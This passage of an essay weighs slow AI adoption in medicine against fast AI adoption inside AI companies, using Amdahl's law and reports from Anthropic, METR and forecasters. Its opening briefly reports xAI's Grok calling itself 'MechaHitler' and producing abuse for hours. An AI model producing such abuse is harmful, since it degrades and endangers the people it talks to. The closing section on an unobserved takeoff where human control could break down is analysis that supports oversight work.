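Alexander says that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. He wrote his reply just after Elon Musk's company xAI released an update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down and then put it back, and people went on asking it factual questions.

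Medicine has bold adopters too, but other hospitals have rarely followed them. The VA's purchase of colonoscopy AI, the Mayo Clinic's large AI team and the Danish and Swedish screening programmes have had no obvious effect on most American hospitals. Patients probably don't choose a hospital for its software, and hospitals that fall behind seldom lose patients to bolder ones. When hospitals did adopt AI at the same time, it was usually because they shared a supplier, such as Epic, or a payer, such as Medicare.

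Alexander's argument depends mostly on software companies and armies, which compete differently than hospitals do. In the AI 2027 scenario, the adopters who matter are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million of American defence contracts with four AI companies. The contracts show spending rather than use, but hospitals are still a poor guide to how quickly a defence ministry will act.

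The medical cases suggest that AI would spread quickly inside AI companies. A company that uses its own models to write code has the same advantages as the medical tools that spread fast: it needs no new equipment, its engineers can correct mistakes, and it gets the benefit itself. It also needs no licence or insurer's approval. How fast armies would adopt AI is harder to predict. Their errors can kill, which favours caution, but one ministry can buy for everyone, as the VA did.

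Kapoor accepts a version of the point about bold adopters where harm is concerned. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor explains that the argument from slow diffusion applies to AI's effects on jobs but not to misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Medicine's slow uptake of AI is therefore no reason to worry less about misuse. Whether misuse causes a disaster depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

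### Obstacles outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that many obstacles lie outside the AI system. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. They also report that the parts of a job that AI takes over are often not the ones that slow it down, since earlier technology has already sped up whatever was easy to speed up. In an eye exam, for example, AI reads the photographs in seconds, but the patient may then wait for an appointment with a specialist.

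Alexander answers that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could help remove the obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He also thinks some supposed speed limits are really weaknesses of current AI. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, the software took so long because it needed so much data, and AI that learned as efficiently as a person would avoid most of the delay.

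The argument about data applies well to learning a skill but less well to proving that the skill helps anyone. In the MASAI trial of mammography AI, fewer than two women in every 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. A trial needs a very large number of women to distinguish a 12% fall in that rate from chance, however skilled the analyst. An AI might predict the result early, but a health authority would need a record of correct predictions before it could rely on one.

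Still, the technology is harder to separate from its surroundings than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A later eye-screening programme needed drops for far fewer patients than the original American trial did, and coding agents might do much of the costly work of fitting a model to each hospital's records. But better AI probably won't produce more eye specialists for some time, or get patients to take a morning off work, so each obstacle has to be judged separately.

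### Amodei and the forecasters

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. But he rejected the idea that it could transform the world in days, because experiments take time, data can be scarce, and laws and habits restrict what people may try. He expected these limits to hold AI back at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. He argued that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects that are hard to detect, so a very effective drug could get through trials faster.

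Kapoor and colleagues cite this forecast as an example of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay discusses the obstacles at length. They disagree with him about how many of them will be overcome, and how soon.

Amodei's later statements are mainly about capability. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would reach the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). By September he was calling on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Neither statement is a reason to expect a screening trial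 to finish sooner.

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three cruxes, or disagreements that lead informed people to different forecasts. The other two are whether larger versions of current models will be enough to reach human-level AI, and how quickly capability would grow after that. Someone can therefore expect human-level AI within a few years and still expect the economy to change slowly.

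Many AI researchers seem to doubt that a machine able to do a job would soon be doing it. In a survey that the review describes, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey dates from 2023, and rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the exact gap of 69 years should not be taken literally.

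Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will gradually settle whether more capable AI would spread faster. The fast uptake of chatbots suggests that the old barriers have fallen, but the lack of large economic effects is consistent with both slow diffusion and a boom only a few years away. The answer may not be clear until much more capable systems are tried in real hospitals and firms.

### A ten-year path from model to benefit

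A short calculation shows what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose that AI can speed up a share *p* of some process and makes that share go *k* times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole process speeds up by:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. The total speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *k* becomes. If AI can't speed up half of a process, even infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed of the whole.

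The next example is an invented path for a new program that reads mammograms. The stage lengths are illustrative, but the two-year wait is roughly how long the MASAI trial had to follow each woman.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Build the model and test it on stored scans | 1 |
| Test it at other hospitals and get it cleared | 1 |
| Set up a trial and enrol women | 2 |
| Wait to see who develops cancer between screenings | 2 |
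| Analyse and publish the results | 1 |
| Buy and install the software, train staff, change routines | 3 |
| Total | 10 |

AI can't shorten the two-year wait, because the software used to read scans doesn't change how long cancers take to appear. The two sides would disagree about most of the other steps. The next table shows how long the whole path would take under three assumptions about what AI speeds up.

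| What AI speeds up | *p* | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model and analysing results | 0.2 | 9.0 years | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |
| Also testing, clearance and enrolment | 0.5 | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Also installation, training and routines | 0.8 | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |

With *p* at 0.2, going from AI that works ten times as fast to AI that works instantly saves about ten weeks. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 while AI still works ten times as fast saves 2.7 years. So once AI is fairly good, the number of stages it can speed up matters far more than how much better it gets at the ones it already handles. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect argue that *p* is low and that better AI would do little to raise it. Alexander expects *p* to rise with capability, because a sufficiently intelligent system would also help with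 clearance, training and politics.

The result depends heavily on what counts as benefit. If a health authority insists on seeing fewer deaths from breast cancer, and this takes ten years of waiting instead of two, the path takes 18 years. No AI could bring it below ten, so the greatest possible speed-up falls from 5 times to 1.8 times.

Amodei's forecast fits 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speed-up, which requires *p* to be at least 0.9 even if AI does its share instantly. But his forecast is about a whole field, which can get around this requirement by running many projects at once. Ten times as many trials would give ten times as many results per year after the initial wait, even if each trial took just as long. The limit would then be how many patients are willing to take part and how many hospitals can run trials.

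### What could raise the share

Using surrogate outcomes, which are measures that doctors can observe sooner and hope will predict the real benefit, would remove the wait. For mammography, the obvious surrogate is the number of cancers found at screening. MASAI's researchers had that number long before the result on interval cancers, and it was much more favorable to AI. A health authority that relied on the surrogate would have had an answer sooner, but only about how many cancers screening found, not about interval cancers.

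Researchers can also test new software on old mammograms from women whose later health they already know, which quickly shows whether it would have flagged cancers that readers missed. These tests can't show how radiologists would have responded to the flags, which is where CAD went wrong. If the computer simulations that Kapoor and colleagues discuss for drugs came to predict trial results reliably, AI could speed up the part of the process that now looks hardest to shorten.

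Rule changes can let clinics use AI during the wait instead of after it, as Britain's early permission for colonoscopy tools does. If an authority lets clinics start once early results look safe, the two-year wait no longer delays adoption. That leaves eight of the ten years, and AI that sped up every one of them tenfold would cut them to about ten months. But patients would get the software years before anyone knew whether it helped them. With CAD, patients were in that position for well over a decade before it was found not to help.

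Rapid progress also creates a problem that the formula leaves out. A trial tests one version of a program, and if models improve quickly, that version is obsolete by the time the results appear. The Kenyan trial, published in 2026, tested a model from 2024. Few regulators have had to decide how far an old trial's results apply to a new model.

### How AI companies use their own models

The strongest evidence for fast adoption in 2026 comes from the AI companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI and where the computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of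 its AI R&D work*.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Because Anthropic sells Claude and relied on it to make these judgments, the trend is more trustworthy than the exact level.

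Going from under 1% to 26% in six months is faster than any of the medical cases. Ambient scribes, the fastest of those, took about two years to reach most Epic hospitals.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee faster progress, just as it didn't guarantee healthier patients in Kenya. Narayanan argued within days of Anthropic's announcement that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks is not the same as making progress faster. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users gain. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will have similar ideas. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI performs every task that can be specified, because the work connecting those tasks is hard to specify.

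The same arithmetic applies here as in the hospital. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If half of a researcher's time went on other work, for example, output could at most double. Kwa stresses that colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the limit for AI research as a whole, where experiments also have to wait for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working five times as fast would roughly double the pace of AI progress, which gives a *p* of about 0.63 in the formula. By Redwood's reading, Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would require staff to work something like 40 times as fast, which implies a *p* of about 0.51. If this simple formula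 holds, the two estimates lead to similar ceilings, with instant labour speeding up progress by about 2.7 times on Redwood's guess and about 2.1 times on Anthropic's estimate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to measure progress itself rather than how much work AI does. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

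The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with plausible values from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. If the pace did double, and the effects of the different causes can be added together, AI raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level and other causes added the remaining 0.2.

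Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In the public version of its August report, the company also wrote cautiously that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in the private version implied 1.97 by METR's calculation, according to Brinsa. METR's separate review of that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

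A small experiment points the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with a newer or an older Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered only one task with an easily measured goal, so it can't show how much the newer model would speed up a whole research programme.

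These results answer part of Narayanan's objection, because METR measured how good the models became, not how much work Claude did. But benchmarks consist of problems with clear answers, and he and his colleagues have long said that AI is weaker on other kinds of problems. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. A company could double its progress on well-specified tasks and still depend on people to choose what to study. As in medicine, test results may be a poor guide to performance on the actual work.

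### A takeoff with slow hospitals

Takeoff, a period of very fast growth in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research, would not require hospitals to change. An AI company can run an experiment, read the result and start the next one within hours or days, on computers it controls, while a cancer screening programme has to wait two years for cancers to appear. Sarma and colleagues describe how capability could grow very fast inside a few companies while the economy outside looks much as before.

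Suppose a good enough model for a new kind of screening would arrive in ten years at the old pace, and hospitals would then need 8.2 years to turn it into a proven benefit. That is the figure for AI that works ten times as fast on a fifth of the path. The benefit would come after 18.2 years. If AI companies doubled their pace, it would come after 13.2 years, and if they produced the model tomorrow, it would still take 8.2. Under the most generous assumption in the table, the same path takes 2.8 years, so even on Alexander's side of the argument, AI could be far beyond any doctor for a few years before the results reach patients.

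*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the fast view into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The figures from Anthropic are evidence about the first claim, while the medical cases are evidence only about the third. Neither therefore refutes the other, though people on each side sometimes argue as if theirs did.

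The AI Futures Project infers that slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters, because the decisive events would take place inside AI companies, governments and armies, and whoever had superintelligence could deal with the remaining obstacles later. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that society has time. They think both benefits and risks come mostly from using AI, so each stage between the laboratory and the bedside gives people a chance to steer it. In their view, people should put more effort into those stages than into slowing research.

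Their inference is sound only for harms and benefits that have to pass through institutions such as hospitals. Narayanan himself regards a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people involved, as the point where human control could break down, and he wants regulators to concentrate on it. Sarma and colleagues add that outsiders would see little of a takeoff inside a company until the company released something. Watching hospitals would therefore probably give no warning of one.
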